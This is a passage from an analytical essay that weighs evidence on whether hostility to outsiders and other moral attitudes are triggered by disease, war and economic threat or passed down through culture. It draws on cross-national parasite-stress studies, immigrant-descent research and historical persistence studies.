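Fincher and Thornhill describe this as adaptive plasticity. A person might judge the local risk of disease by how often they fall ill, by seeing sick people, or by hearing about illness, and then adopt whichever values around them suit that risk. The innate part therefore selects among learned values. This brings the theory close to Buchanan and Powell's, and makes it just as hard to separate from the effects of transmitted culture.

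Mícheál de Barra and Valerie Curtis (2012), in *Are the pathogens of out-groups really more dangerous?*, dispute the idea that strangers carry more dangerous infections. Parasites evolve faster than their hosts and are often best at infecting the hosts they live among, so a stranger's parasites may be less dangerous than a neighbour's. The epidemics that followed Europeans to the Americas are a counterexample, but those populations had been apart for thousands of years, while the strangers our ancestors met usually lived much closer.

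Florian van Leeuwen and Michael Bang Petersen (2018) asked people in the United States and India how comfortable they would be with physical contact with people shown in photographs. Signs of infection made participants less comfortable, but they did not avoid members of other groups in the way the theory predicts. People may have evolved to avoid anyone who looks sick, regardless of group.

### Correlations across countries and states

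Fincher and Thornhill gave each country a parasite-stress score. It combined the World Health Organization's estimate of healthy years lost to 28 infectious diseases with the prevalence of diseases that people can catch from one another. They compared this score with an index of how much people valued family ties and religion, based largely on the World Values Survey. The two correlated at 0.71 across 65 countries, and a similar comparison of 43 American states or groups of states gave 0.66. After controls for income, the distribution of resources and civil liberties, a country one standard deviation higher in parasite stress still scored 0.28 to 0.59 standard deviations higher on the various measures of family ties and religiosity.

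Those effects are large, but they concern reliance on relatives and church attendance, not hostility to foreigners. Fincher and Thornhill link the two using studies in which more religious people were more prejudiced against non-believers, so the evidence about outsiders is indirect.

A better argument for the theory comes from comparing kinds of disease. Thornhill, Fincher and colleagues (2010), in *Zoonotic and Non-Zoonotic Diseases in Relation to Human Personality and Societal Values*, sorted 311 infectious diseases by how people catch them. Avoiding strangers offers no protection against diseases such as rabies, which people catch only from animals. If the theory is right, values should therefore correlate only with diseases that pass between people, and the study found this pattern. In the 2012 data, diseases that pass between people correlated with family ties and religiosity at 0.40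 to 0.65, while diseases caught only from animals correlated at between −0.17 and 0.17.

But poverty could produce the same contrast. Cholera, measles and hookworm spread where people lack clean water, vaccines and doctors, while Lyme disease, which people catch from ticks, is common in some of the richest places. In Fincher and Thornhill's data, the prevalence of diseases that pass between people correlated at 0.76 with the healthy years lost to infection, compared with 0.16 for diseases caught from animals.

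### What the reanalyses found

Neighbouring countries such as Belgium and the Netherlands share a climate and much of their history, so counting them as separate confirmations of a theory exaggerates its support. Fincher and Thornhill tried to allow for this by averaging the data for countries within each of six world regions, and every correlation stayed positive. But six data points are very little evidence, and countries within a region still resemble some neighbours more than others.

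In *Parasites and politics* (2018), Bromham, Hua and colleagues reanalysed data from 50 countries. They estimated shared ancestry from a family tree of the countries' main languages, and proximity from the distance between the countries' centres. They then tested whether parasites predicted each trait after accounting for related traits, climate, population and the number of bird and mammal species.

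| Trait | Link with parasites after allowing for ancestry and distance | What else could account for it |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritarianism | Weak for current disease, absent for historical disease | Traditionalism |
| Democracy | Present for current disease, absent for historical disease | Traditionalism |
| Language diversity | Present | Traditionalism and religiosity |
| Traditionalism | Present | Bird and mammal species, which predict it better |
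| Collectivism | Present but weaker | Latitude, or bird and mammal species |
| Religiosity | Present | Latitude, which predicts it better |

The comparison with birds and latitude is a harsh test. If parasites thrive in warm, wet places and change people's values, latitude will predict values too. It may even predict them better than parasite levels do, because disease statistics are poor and latitude is known exactly. Bromham and colleagues accept that parasites might still drive culture, but they show that the correlations between countries are no better evidence for an effect of parasites than for an effect of birds.

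Daniel Hruschka and Joseph Henrich (2013), in *Institutions, Parasites and the Persistence of In-group Preferences*, found that government effectiveness explained favouritism towards one's own group better than parasites did. People who can rely on courts, clinics and pensions need their relatives less. Effective governments also reduce disease, so they may account for part of the correlation between parasites and favouritism.

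*A Hierarchical Bayesian Analysis of Parasite Prevalence and Sociocultural Outcomes* compares 51 districts in eight Latin American countries. It estimates the prevalence of intestinal roundworm from tests on 170,220 people and relates it to survey answers from 5,558 people in the same districts. Its multilevel model accounts for the uncertainty in each estimate, which national averages ignore. In districts with more roundworm, people were more favourable to democracy and less favourable to collectivism, the opposite of what the theory predicts. They were also more religious, as predicted, but this link became negative and unreliable after reasonable controls. The paper argues instead that structural racism and unequal access to sanitation produce both the infections and the cultural differences.

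Roundworm is only one parasite, and it may be a poor cue of danger from strangers because people catch it from contaminated soil and food. But Thornhill and Fincher can't easily dismiss it, because they count hookworm, which spreads through soil in a similar way, among the diseases that should matter.

Hackman and Hruschka (2013), in *Fast Life Histories, Not Pathogens*, found that the apparent effects of parasites on homicide, child maltreatment and family ties across American states were due to sexually transmitted diseases. They could explain the remaining pattern by earlier childbearing in risky environments, so these infections may simply mark the places where people have children early.

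### Strict customs or closed borders?

The theory could mean that disease makes people avoid other groups, or that it makes them follow their own group's rules more closely. Tybur, Inbar and colleagues (2016), in *Parasite stress and pathogen avoidance relate to distinct dimensions of political ideology*, compared these ideas using data from more than 11,000 people in 30 countries. A country's parasite stress and a person's sensitivity to disgust were both more closely related to traditionalism than to support for dominance and barriers between groups.

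Elizabeth Cashdan and Matthew Steele (2013) studied the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, a set of 186 mostly small-scale societies. Societies with more disease put more emphasis on teaching children obedience than self-reliance, but they were not more xenophobic, more loyal to the group or less in contact with other groups. This counts heavily against the theory that disease narrows moral concern, because these societies live with infection much as our ancestors did. In *Pathogens and Politics*, Murray, Schaller and Suedfeld (2013) found in the same sample that societies with more disease had more authoritarian government, even after controlling for threats such as war and famine. Famine also predicted authoritarian government. But neither authoritarian government nor strict upbringing necessarily makes people hostile to neighbouring groups.

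Disease may also have affected politics more in the past. Brown, Walasek and colleagues (2023), in *Political Attitudes and Disease Threat*, compared parasite stress in American states with how conservative each state's voters were between 1960 and 2006. The two were strongly correlated in the 1960s and 1970s, but the correlation was about half as large after about 1985. Among 44,298 American Facebook users, the link between disease levels in a person's state and their politics was strongest for people aged about 40 and over, and weakest for those in their late twenties and younger.

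Brown and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that early life fixes people's sensitivity to infection. But users of about 40 were born around 1970, when American deaths from infection had already fallen low, so disease in their own childhoods can hardly explain their politics. Their parents or grandparents may have passed on attitudes formed when infection was deadlier, which would be cultural transmission. The analysis over time also did not control for other changes between 1960 and 2006. The states with the most infection include much of the South, where the civil rights movement and the realignment of the parties transformed politics in those years.

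### Ebola and COVID-19

Epidemics are a better test than comparisons between countries, because the danger changes while a country's history and climate stay the same. One study found that during the 2014 Ebola outbreak, Americans became more likely to say they would vote Republican as internet searches for Ebola rose. Leonid Tiokhin and Daniel Hruschka found no such effect after accounting for drift in polls and searches over time, which can make unrelated trends appear related.

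COVID-19 gave researchers a far larger shock, and the results conflict:

- In Germany, Lucas Drouhot and colleagues (2021) had a survey on diversity in the field as the pandemic arrived. Support for a diverse society did not fall.
- In the Czech Republic, Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues (2021) let 2,186 people give money to others or take it away. Participants first reminded of the pandemic treated people from the European Union, the United States and Asia worse.
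- In the United States, Runjing Lu and Sophie Yanying Sheng found that searches and tweets containing a slur against Chinese people rose after an area's first diagnosed case.

Brown and colleagues also describe a survey of six European countries in which people more exposed to the pandemic had stronger ethnic national identities. Another study they describe found no effect of COVID threat on ethnocentrism.

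The Czech experiment supports the conditional account most strongly, because Bartoš and colleagues assigned the reminders at random and the hostility extended to people whom nobody blamed for the virus. But the experiment measured a brief reaction in people who had spent weeks hearing that the virus came from abroad. The American slurs targeted the one group that politicians and broadcasters kept linking to the disease, as we would expect if people had learned the hostility. Conservatives also tended to worry less about COVID than liberals did, the opposite of what the theory would lead us to expect.

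### What war does to cooperation

In *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (2016), Michal Bauer, Christopher Blattman and colleagues reviewed nearly 20 studies with data from more than 40 countries. People who had lived through more violence generally took part more in local groups, went to more community meetings and behaved more generously in experimental games. The average effects were modest, around a tenth of a standard deviation on many measures.

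Survivors of war violence may be more active citizens because armed groups targeted people who were already active, such as village leaders. Blattman (2009) reduced this problem by studying northern Uganda, where the Lord's Resistance Army abducted boys and young men largely according to who was within reach. Those abducted were later about a quarter more likely to vote and about twice as likely to be community leaders. Results were similar in Sierra Leone, and the pattern held in enough different wars that selection is unlikely to explain all of it.

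People who cooperate more with their neighbours may be hostile, indifferent or kind to outsiders. The review found only some indication that war strengthens bias towards one's own group, since few studies had separated insiders from outsiders. *War's Enduring Effects on the Development of Egalitarian Motivations and In-Group Biases* (Bauer, Alessandra Cassar and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment that did separate them. Children in Georgia after the 2008 war with Russia, and adults in Sierra Leone after its civil war, chose how to divide rewards with someone from their own group or someone from further away. Those more affected by war became more egalitarian towards their own group, but their treatment of outsiders did not change.

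This widens the gap between insiders and outsiders without making anyone treat outsiders worse. The outsiders in the experiment were also strangers from a distant place, not from the enemy's side. The experiment therefore supports a version of the conditional account in which danger strengthens loyalty, but gives less support to one in which danger shrinks concern for everyone else.

Other studies show that war can push in several directions:

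- After the 2010 riots in Osh, Kyrgyzstan, Anselm Hager and colleagues found that Uzbeks in the affected neighbourhoods became less generous towards Kyrgyz people, and about equally less generous towards fellow Uzbeks.
- In Tajikistan, where neighbours had fought on different sides, Alessandra Cassar and colleagues found that victims of the civil war trusted people in their own community less.
- In Liberia, Alexandra Hartman and Benjamin Morse studied about 1,500 people during a refugee crisis in 2010 and 2011. Those who had suffered violence in Liberia's own civil war hosted more refugees and showed less bias against those of other ethnic or religious groups.

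The Liberian result is the hardest for the conditional account to explain. Past danger seems to have made people more sympathetic to others in danger, even across the group boundaries that the account predicts should harden. A defender could say that the war was over and the refugees posed no threat. That defence requires the response to danger to fade in peacetime, but the extra cooperation found elsewhere lasted for years.

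Evidence of real hostility comes mainly from studies of terrorism. Amélie Godefroidt (2023) combined 325 studies of more than 400,000 people and found that terrorism is associated with more hostility to outsiders, but the average correlation was just over 0.1. Some of these studies allow causal conclusions. Joscha Legewie (2013) used a European survey that was under way when bombs killed more than 200 people in Bali in October 2002. In some countries but not others, people interviewed after the attack viewed immigrants more negatively than people interviewed just before it. The immigrants had nothing to do with the bombing, so the hostility spread beyond the culprits. However, respondents learned about the attack entirely from the media.

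### Does the age at exposure matter?

In the experiment in Georgia and Sierra Leone, war mainly affected people who lived through it between the ages of about 7 and 20. It had no measurable effect on younger children and a weaker effect on older adults. Developmental plasticity predicts this kind of sensitive period.

In *A war is forever* (2019), Pierluigi Conzo and Francesco Salustri found that Europeans whose region saw fighting in the Second World War during their first six years of life trusted others less and took part less in social life when they were over 50. Exposure at this earlier age may work through a different process. A small child in a war can lose food, sleep and a parent's attention, and any of these might affect trust for life, whereas an older child also understands that there are two sides and which one is theirs. Children become able to learn what a war is about at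 around 7, so that age doesn't favour an innate switch over learning.

### Feeling threatened and feeling poor

In *Intergroup Threat and Outgroup Attitudes* (2006), Blake Riek, Eric Mania and Samuel Gaertner combined 95 samples of people who reported both how threatened they felt by another group and what they thought of it. People who saw the other group as a threat to jobs, safety or power tended to view it more negatively, as did those who saw it as a threat to their own group's values. The correlations were typically around 0.4, several times larger than those for terrorism.

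Much of that difference probably comes from how researchers measured threat. Someone who dislikes immigrants will readily agree that immigrants take jobs, so the dislike may produce the reported threat. Questions about threat and dislike may even measure almost the same attitude. The conditional account depends on real danger having an effect, so the smaller figures from wars and attacks are more informative.

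Experiments can avoid this problem by randomly assigning some people to feel poor. Amy Krosch and David Amodio (2014), in *Economic scarcity alters the perception of race*, found that scarcity led participants to see mixed-race faces as "Blacker" and to form darker mental images of Black faces. Other participants then allocated less money to the faces imagined under scarcity. But the samples were small, and the scarcity was artificial and lasted only minutes.

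Michael O'Donnell and colleagues (2021) repeated 20 similar studies on the psychology of scarcity, many of which had prompted people to think about lacking something. A few results held up well, but many did not. An attempt to repeat Griskevicius's findings on mortality and patience also failed. These failures are a reason for caution about comparable experiments on disease, cited by Weisfeld (2019) in *The Role of Parasites in Shaping Human Values*, in which flu vaccination and hand washing reduced prejudice.

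Threat doesn't always affect people in the same way. Siltala (2020), in *In Search of the Missing Links Between Economic Insecurity and Political Protest*, reviews evidence that threats can make tolerant people more authoritarian. But he also cites work in which liberals under threat who were reminded of their basic values, including fairness between groups, held to them more firmly. If threat strengthens whatever people already believe, the outcome depends on what they have learned.

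### Recessions and race

Carl Hovland and Robert Sears (1940) compared the price of cotton with the number of lynchings in the American South from 1882 to 1930. Lynchings were more common when cotton was worth less, with correlations of roughly −0.6 to −0.7. For decades, textbooks repeated the result as proof that economic hardship causes racial violence.

Donald Green, Jack Glaser and Andrew Rich (1998), in *From lynching to gay bashing*, found that the correlation between cotton prices and lynchings disappeared when they extended the data into the 1930s. The Depression was the worst slump in American history, but lynchings did not rise accordingly. They also found no link between unemployment and hate crimes in New York City between 1987 and 1995. Both lynchings and cotton prices had long-term trends before 1930, and two trends can correlate strongly without either causing the other.

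Few people commit hate crimes, so a small change in ordinary attitudes might not show up in hate crime figures. In *Reexamining the Link Between Economic Downturns and Racial Antipathy*, Emily Bianchi, Erika Hall and Sarah Lee (2018) examined several decades of surveys. White Americans felt less warmly towards Black Americans during downturns and were more willing to accept inequality between groups. Black musicians also had fewer hits during downturns, and Black candidates for Congress won less often. The effects were small, but they fit a conditional response because they follow the economy up and down. This evidence is limited because there have been few recessions and each coincided with other national events.

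Studies of trade give stronger evidence about causes. The growth of China's exports after 2000 did the most harm in places where long-established industries competed with them. Cameron Ballard-Rosa and colleagues (2021) found that people in the British regions most affected held more authoritarian values. David Autor and colleagues (2020) found that American counties most exposed to Chinese imports became more likely to elect conservative Republicans if most residents were white, and liberal Democrats if most were not. An innate response to economic loss could have produced these opposite shifts only if people's existing loyalties determined how they interpreted the loss.

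### Causes, sizes and learning

Of the three cues, the causal evidence is strongest for violence, but the clearest effect of violence is to increase cooperation within one's own group. Its effect on hostility to outsiders is smaller and less consistent. Some causal evidence suggests that economic loss increases authoritarian values and voting. The causal evidence is weakest for disease, even though its correlations are the largest.

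These effects are small compared with the historical changes. Suppose that attitudes to interracial marriage form a bell curve, and that people approve if they fall above a fixed point on it. For approval to rise from 4% to 94%, as it did in Gallup's polls, the average attitude must shift by about 3.3 standard deviations. A correlation of 0.1 between exposure to terrorism and hostility amounts to a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations between equally sized groups of exposed and unexposed people. That is about a sixteenth of the historical shift, and would move approval from 50% to about 58%.

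The comparison may be unfair to the conditional account, because a bombing lasts a day while a secure upbringing lasts years, and conformity can enlarge a small initial change. But the worst recession since the 1930s should then have had a visible effect too, since it took away some of people's security. Gallup found that approval of interracial marriage still rose, from 77% in 2007 to 86% in 2011.

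None of these studies shows a moral response that people could not have learned. The closest evidence is an experiment on the immune system described by Fincher and Thornhill. People who looked at pictures of pox, skin lesions and sneezing then showed a stronger immune response when researchers exposed their blood cells to bacteria. Pictures of a person pointing a gun had no such effect. People are not taught how to produce an immune response, so some of this response is probably innate, although they may have learned to recognise illness. The experiment did not measure moral attitudes.

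Research on children suggests that even avoiding sick people depends partly on learning. Katy-Ann Blacker and Vanessa LoBue (2016) let children aged 4 to 7 play near an adult who seemed to have a cold. Those who understood how illness spread were more likely to keep away.

Jan Häusser and colleagues (2019) tested whether hunger, which few people learn to link with outsiders, affects generosity in four studies with 795 people. Going without food lowered participants' blood sugar and made them hungrier, but it had no significant effect on how much money or food they shared. Across all the tasks combined, the effect was at most very small, about 0.1 standard deviations. The studies measured generosity in general, so hunger could still affect how people treat outsiders.

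## Do people in the same place keep the morals of their ancestors?

Epidemics, wars and recessions change the conditions around people who have already absorbed their parents' values. Migration, by contrast, puts people with different ancestors into the same conditions. If conditions evoke morals, the children of Turkish, Mexican and Swedish immigrants who grow up in one country should come to hold similar moral views. If people learn morals from their elders, the children's views should still differ by their parents' country of origin.

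Suppose a couple in their twenties leave a dangerous, intolerant country for a safe, tolerant one. The table shows whose attitudes each family member would be expected to share.

| | Conditions set attitudes in youth | Conditions can change attitudes at any age | People learn mainly from parents | People learn mainly from the society around them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The couple | Old country's | New country's | Old country's | Old country's, drifting towards the new |
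| Their children | New country's | New country's | Old country's | Mostly the new country's |
| Their grandchildren | New country's | New country's | Old country's, weaker after intermarriage | New country's |

These children get new teachers as well as new conditions, so growing agreement is only weak evidence for the conditional account. If a difference persists among children raised in the same conditions, that is stronger evidence against the account, at least in its pure form.

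Children of immigrants never live in quite the same conditions as their classmates, though. They may be poorer or face discrimination, and a defender of the conditional account could attribute any remaining difference to these conditions. A better test would follow families who move to a country that is safe and rich but intolerant. The conditional account predicts that their children will be more tolerant than both their parents and their neighbours, while an account based on learning does not.

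### Women's work and the plough

Economists have used this design mostly to study whether women work outside the home. Fogli and Fernandez (2009), in *Culture*, studied American women with immigrant parents. They measured the culture each family brought with it by the share of women who had worked in the parents' country and the number of children women had there. Both measures helped predict how much the daughters worked and how many children they had. Fernandez (2007), in *Women, Work, and Culture*, found that attitudes in the country of ancestry also predicted how much such women worked.

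In *The Transmission of Women's Fertility, Human Capital, and Work Orientation*, Blau, Kahn and colleagues found that the habits of women in the mother's country generally predicted a daughter's work and fertility better than the habits of women in the father's country did. A purely conditional explanation has difficulty accounting for this difference, because a girl whose parents come from different countries still grows up in one household, with one income and one set of neighbours. Learning from her mother explains it more easily.

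The most detailed study, *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn, 2013), tests an idea of the economist Ester Boserup. Ploughing takes a lot of upper-body strength, either to pull the plough or to control the animal that pulls it, whereas women could use hoes and digging sticks while watching their children. In societies that ploughed, men therefore worked the fields and women worked at home. Boserup thought people came to see this arrangement as natural and kept that belief after most of them had left farming.

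Alesina and colleagues combined modern data on women's work with records of how pre-industrial societies farmed. After controlling for income, climate and other features of the ancestral societies, they found that the share of women in the labour force was about 12 percentage points lower in countries where everyone's ancestors had ploughed than in countries where nobody's had.

Societies that already thought women belonged at home might have been quicker to adopt the plough, so the study compared populations by which crops their ancestors' land suited. Ploughs help a great deal with wheat, barley and rye, which need large areas prepared in a short time, and help less with sorghum and millet. Populations whose ancestors lived on land suited to wheat, barley and rye have less equal gender roles today. When the study estimated the plough's effect using only differences in crop suitability,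 the gap in women's work roughly doubled, to between 22 and 25 points. This estimate assumes that the choice of cereal affects modern gender roles only through the plough, which nobody can fully verify.

For the descent test, Alesina and colleagues used survey data from 1994 to 2011 on women in the United States with at least one immigrant parent. The largest comparison included about 57,000 women.

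- Women whose ancestors ploughed were 4.3 to 6.2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force, depending on whether the analysis used the father's country, the mother's, or only families where both parents came from the same one.
- Among married women the gap was larger, at 9.4 to 13.6 points.
- A husband's ancestry mattered as well. Wives of men whose ancestors ploughed were 4.5 to 6.5 points less likely to be in the labour force.

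A European survey gave a similar result for attitudes. About a third of the children of immigrants agreed that men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. Having ancestors who farmed with ploughs raised agreement by 7 to 9 points.

These families no longer needed a plough, so the condition that supposedly produced the norm was gone. By comparing the 4.3 to 6.2 points with the 12-point gap between countries, Alesina and colleagues estimate that beliefs passed down in families account for roughly 35% to 50% of the plough's effect. They attribute the rest to laws, markets and institutions that developed alongside those beliefs. That remainder would also include any effect of present conditions on women's attitudes, but it would include whatever the daughters learned from other Americans too.

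The estimate has weak points. Emigrants are not typical of their home countries, and where many families from one country live close together, they may recreate its informal rules. Going out to work depends on money and childcare as well as moral belief.

If each later generation kept the same share of the difference, granddaughters would keep about 12% to 25% of it. Francesco Giavazzi, Ivan Petkov and Fabio Schiantarelli studied these later generations in the United States in *Culture: Persistence and Evolution* (2019) and found less persistence than studies limited to immigrants' children had suggested. Some attitudes converged on the American norm much faster than others. A norm can fade this quickly among scattered migrants and still last for centuries in their home country, where parents, neighbours and laws all reinforce it.

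### Attitudes to homosexuality

Attitudes to homosexuality are closer to the values Inglehart's theory is about. Röder (2015), in *Immigrants' attitudes towards homosexuality*, used a European survey from 2002 to 2008 to compare natives with immigrants and their children. The respondents lived in 27 countries, and those with a migrant background had roots in 186. All of them said how far they agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish.

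Migrants' views reflected opinion in their country of origin long after they had moved. But their views also changed during their lives and between parents and children, and the country of origin mattered less over time. Religious differences, especially between Muslims and others, persisted across generations. Röder suggests that the survey probably understates the gap between migrants and natives, because less integrated migrants are less likely to take part.

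Norris and Inglehart, cited by Röder, found that Muslim migrants' views on gender equality, sexual freedom, democracy and religion were about halfway between those of people in their countries of origin and those of people in the countries where they now lived. This gives a rough idea of how fast attitudes change. A shift this large among people who moved as adults would be evidence against the idea that attitudes are permanently fixed in youth. But some of the difference reflects who chooses to leave. For example, Poles who moved to western Europe already accepted homosexuality more than Poles who stayed.

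Religious teaching seems to matter where the attitudes of younger Muslims differ. *What Shapes Attitudes Toward Homosexuality among European Muslims?*, a study of eight rounds of the same European survey, found that Muslims who grew up in western Europe were more negative about homosexuality if they went to mosque regularly. The norms of the country of origin strongly predicted the attitudes of first-generation migrants. In Radboud University's *How do Western European Muslims view homosexuality?*, the researcher Niels Spierings says that people raised in Europe who go to mosque less often seem more detached from the norms of their parents' country.

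Strict parents are more likely to take their children to mosque, and they also pass on their values. Whether the mosque or the parents have more influence, the differences among these young people seem to depend heavily on what others taught them. Economic insecurity may also play a part. Migrants on the economic margins change their views less than others do, as Inglehart would expect, though this may also be because they have fewer colleagues and friends from whom to learn the local view.

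### Distrust after the slave trade

Gender and sexuality are only loosely related to the danger that Buchanan and Powell have in mind. Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon (2011) tested the effect of danger more directly in *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*. Between about 1400 and 1900, raiders and traders took millions of people from Africa, and neighbours or even relatives sold some of the victims. Nunn and Wantchekon found that trust in relatives, neighbours and members of other groups is lower today among Africans whose ethnic groups lost the most people.

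Many Africans no longer live where their ancestors did, so the study could separate ancestry from place. It compared the number of slaves taken from a person's ethnic group with the number taken from the area where that person now lives. Higher numbers on either measure were associated with lower trust, but the association with ancestry was about twice as strong.

The raids ended more than a century before the survey, but people who live side by side still differ in how much they trust others, depending on what happened to their ancestors. Adults in the 2000s had no direct experience of the raids, so any innate response to that danger would have had to reach them through what their families said and did. However, people who have little trust in anyone, even relatives, do not necessarily draw a sharper line between insiders and outsiders.

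### Ecology and ancestry in 172 societies

Immigrant families live among people who try to change them or at least expect them to change. Mathew and Perreault (2015), in *Behavioural variation in 172 small-scale societies*, instead compared Native American societies that had lived for many generations in western North America, in territories that included high mountains, coasts and deserts. If people mostly work out how to live from the conditions around them, societies in similar surroundings should behave alike. If they mostly copy their elders, societies with related languages should behave alike even when their surroundings differ.

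Mathew and Perreault examined 457 traits that a society either had or lacked, in areas such as food, technology, marriage, kinship and ritual. For each trait, they used 17 predictors that described the local ecology, the society's position on a family tree of languages, and its distance from other societies. They tried all 131,071 possible combinations of predictors and chose the best one by a standard criterion that rewards accuracy and penalises extra predictors. They then added up the sizes of the effects, counting both language and distance as cultural history, since people inherit customs from ancestors and borrow them from neighbours. Cultural history outweighed ecology for about 70% of the traits.

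Perreault says in ASU News' *How we were raised, not physical environment, explains human behavior* that this cultural inertia may have lasted up to 15,000 years.

Mary Towner, Mark Grote and Monique Borgerhoff Mulder (2016) tried to repeat the analysis and objected to much of it. Their main criticism is that it compared sums of unequal numbers of predictors. By their count, 11 of the 17 predictors described cultural history and 6 described ecology, so even if every predictor were random noise, the sum for cultural history would be about 1.8 times as large as the sum for ecology. The apparent evidence for very deep history has the same problem, since the measures of the oldest language groupings also contained the most predictors. They also found that 24 of the 457 models failed to reach a stable solution, and that the estimated effects for the trait "salt added to food" ran into the quadrillions.

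Replying in *Cultural history, not ecological environment, is the main determinant of human behaviour*, Mathew and Perreault argue that the selection criterion already keeps noise out. This is only partly right, because the criterion lets in a predictor made of pure noise about 16% of the time, so the side with more predictors would still gain more false effects. Their better answer is that they repeated the analysis with a correction for noise, and again without the 29 traits that had the most extreme estimates, and report the same result.

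A bigger difficulty with using the result against the conditional account is that neighbouring societies share many conditions that the ecological predictors may have missed, such as raids by a common enemy. In the analysis, any effect of those conditions appears as an effect of distance, and so of cultural history. Mathew and Perreault point to an error in the opposite direction, because some of the apparent effect of ecology comes from customs that people adapted to local conditions over generations and then taught. Nobody knows which error is larger. Few of the 457 traits are moral attitudes, so the study is better evidence about baskets and marriage customs than about concern for outsiders.

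Towner and colleagues also reject the question. They argue that people adapt to their surroundings partly by learning from others, and that nobody seriously proposes that each generation invents its behaviour from scratch. Mathew and Perreault reply that several researchers stress evolved responses at the expense of culture. They name Tooby and Cosmides as examples, although those two also expected ideas to spread between people.

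### Honour in the American South

White men in the American South have long had higher rates of homicide than white men in the North, particularly for killings that grow out of arguments. In *Culture of Honor* (1996), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen trace this to herding. Thieves can drive off a herd in one night, so where the law was weak, a herdsman protected his animals by becoming known for answering any insult with force. Many of the South's early settlers were Scots-Irish from herding regions. Their descendants kept the norm after most had given up herding and gained police and courts.

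Buchanan and Powell themselves treat this as a case of cultural inertia, in which a norm outlasts the conditions that made it useful.

Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues tested the idea in 1996 on white male students at the University of Michigan. An accomplice bumped into some of them in a corridor and insulted them. The stress hormone cortisol rose by 79% in insulted Southerners, compared with 42% in Southerners who were not insulted. In Northerners it rose by 33% after an insult and 39% without one.

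The groups were small, and the design can't show that the difference came from teaching. The students were all living in Michigan by then, but they had grown up in different regions, and the South was poorer and more violent. An innate disposition set by a dangerous childhood would produce the same result. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test people of Southern ancestry who had grown up in the North.

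The link between herding and homicide is disputed. Rebekah Chu, Craig Rivera and Colin Loftin (2000) re-examined the claim that white men kill more often in Southern counties that once relied on herding than in those that relied on crops, and found that white poverty could explain the difference. Poverty is a present condition, so their result favours the conditional account, or a simple economic explanation, over morals inherited from ancestors.

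Pauline Grosjean's *A History of Violence* (2014) examines descent more directly. In the South, counties with more Scots-Irish settlers in the 1790 census have more homicides by white offenders today. The link is missing in other places where Scots-Irish families settled. Grosjean argues that the norm survived where courts and government were weak because a reputation for violence remained useful there. The pattern seems to depend on both ancestry, which determined which communities had the norm, and local conditions, which determined whether they kept it.

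### Can taught beliefs count as cues?

Buchanan and Powell can answer most of this evidence because they count being taught about a threat as detecting one. Descendants of people who suffered slave raids may distrust others because their families told them to, and the theory would treat this distrust as an expression of the conditional disposition.

The conditional account then fits every result of the descent test. Shared conditions would explain agreement among children of different descent, and different teaching from their elders about danger would explain disagreement, so neither result supports the account. It is also hard to see what the innate part adds, which supports Clarke's complaint that Buchanan and Powell's commitment to innateness is unnecessary.

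One surviving claim is that beliefs about danger should matter more than other lessons, and that correcting a mistaken one should soften the attitude it produced. Daniel Hopkins, John Sides and Jack Citrin (2019) came close to testing this in seven survey experiments on Americans, who tend to overestimate how many immigrants live in the United States. Accurate figures made people's estimates more realistic but did little to change their attitudes to immigration. This is only mild evidence against the claim, because a large group is not necessarily dangerous, and a single statistic may be too weak a cue to reverse years of contrary messages.

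A version of the conditional account that evidence could refute would have to separate the danger people face from what others tell them about it. It could make these claims:

- Researchers can measure the danger someone grew up with, from local rates of violence, infection and hunger, without asking about anyone's attitudes.
- Among people who grew up equally safe, hostility to outsiders that came from their ancestors fades from one generation to the next. It fades faster than customs that have no connection with danger, such as recipes or wedding rituals.
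- When danger rises, people become more exclusivist whatever their descent, including those whose elders taught them to welcome strangers.

In this version, people can still learn who the outsiders are and that they are dangerous, but the lesson weakens over generations if nothing in people's lives confirms it. If the great-grandchildren of migrants had lost the family language and recipes but still hated the family's old enemies, that would be strong evidence against the theory. Researchers would have to compare families with similar amounts of contact with the outsiders, because avoidance can keep hostility alive on its own.

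Existing studies don't provide this comparison. The fading of origin-country attitudes to homosexuality fits the second claim, but learning from classmates could also explain it. The distrust that followed the slave trade fits the claim badly, because it has lasted more than a century after the danger ended. Colonial violence and civil wars in much of Africa may have sustained it during that time. But people who live in the same area today share many of those later dangers, and those whose ancestors suffered most from the slave trade still trust others less.

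### When people keep traditions

People also differ in how much they rely on tradition, and conditions may affect this. According to *History as evolution* (2021), relying on tradition works as long as a society's environment is fairly stable. A grandmother's advice will probably still be good if the climate, the enemies and the trade routes are the same as in her youth, but it may be harmful if they have all changed.

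Giuliano and Nunn (2020), in *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*, tested this by measuring how much average temperature varied between 20-year generations from the year 500 to 1900. Populations whose ancestors lived in a more stable climate now think it more important to maintain tradition, and their traditions have changed less. The pattern appeared across countries, ethnic groups and the descendants of immigrants.

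The individual-level results are less secure than they first appeared. Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding cultural persistence and change*, compared the paper's description of its methods with its code and found several major inconsistencies. A published correction dealt with some of them, but others remain and affect a substantial portion of the observations. When they made the code match the text, the relationship between ancestral climate and respect for tradition became more nuanced.

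If the pattern holds, part of what looks like pure cultural inheritance follows a conditional rule, roughly "trust your elders when the world stays the same". This would help explain why some moral differences between people of different ancestry last for centuries and others disappear in two generations. It could also help explain rapid moral change, since people whose lives differ greatly from their parents' would have less reason to copy them.

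But the finding for immigrants' descendants makes it hard to treat the rule as an innate response in each person. They grew up in the same modern country, yet their respect for tradition still varied with the climate their ancestors had experienced elsewhere. If each of them had adjusted to the stability of their own surroundings, that link should have disappeared. They seem to have inherited a habit of respecting tradition much as people inherit a religion, so the conditional rule would describe how cultures evolve over many generations. A study of people who lived through sudden upheaval in childhood could show whether individuals follow the rule too. If they do, these people should give less weight to their parents' customs than people of the same descent who had quieter childhoods.

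## Can changing conditions explain when morals changed, and which ones?

If changing conditions cause moral change, they should explain why it happened when it did, and why people came to accept some groups and practices while their views of others stayed the same. Three well-dated changes allow a check on both points: American opinion on same-sex relations, the liberalisation of the 1960s, and the British campaign against the slave trade.

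### How fast can new generations change the average?

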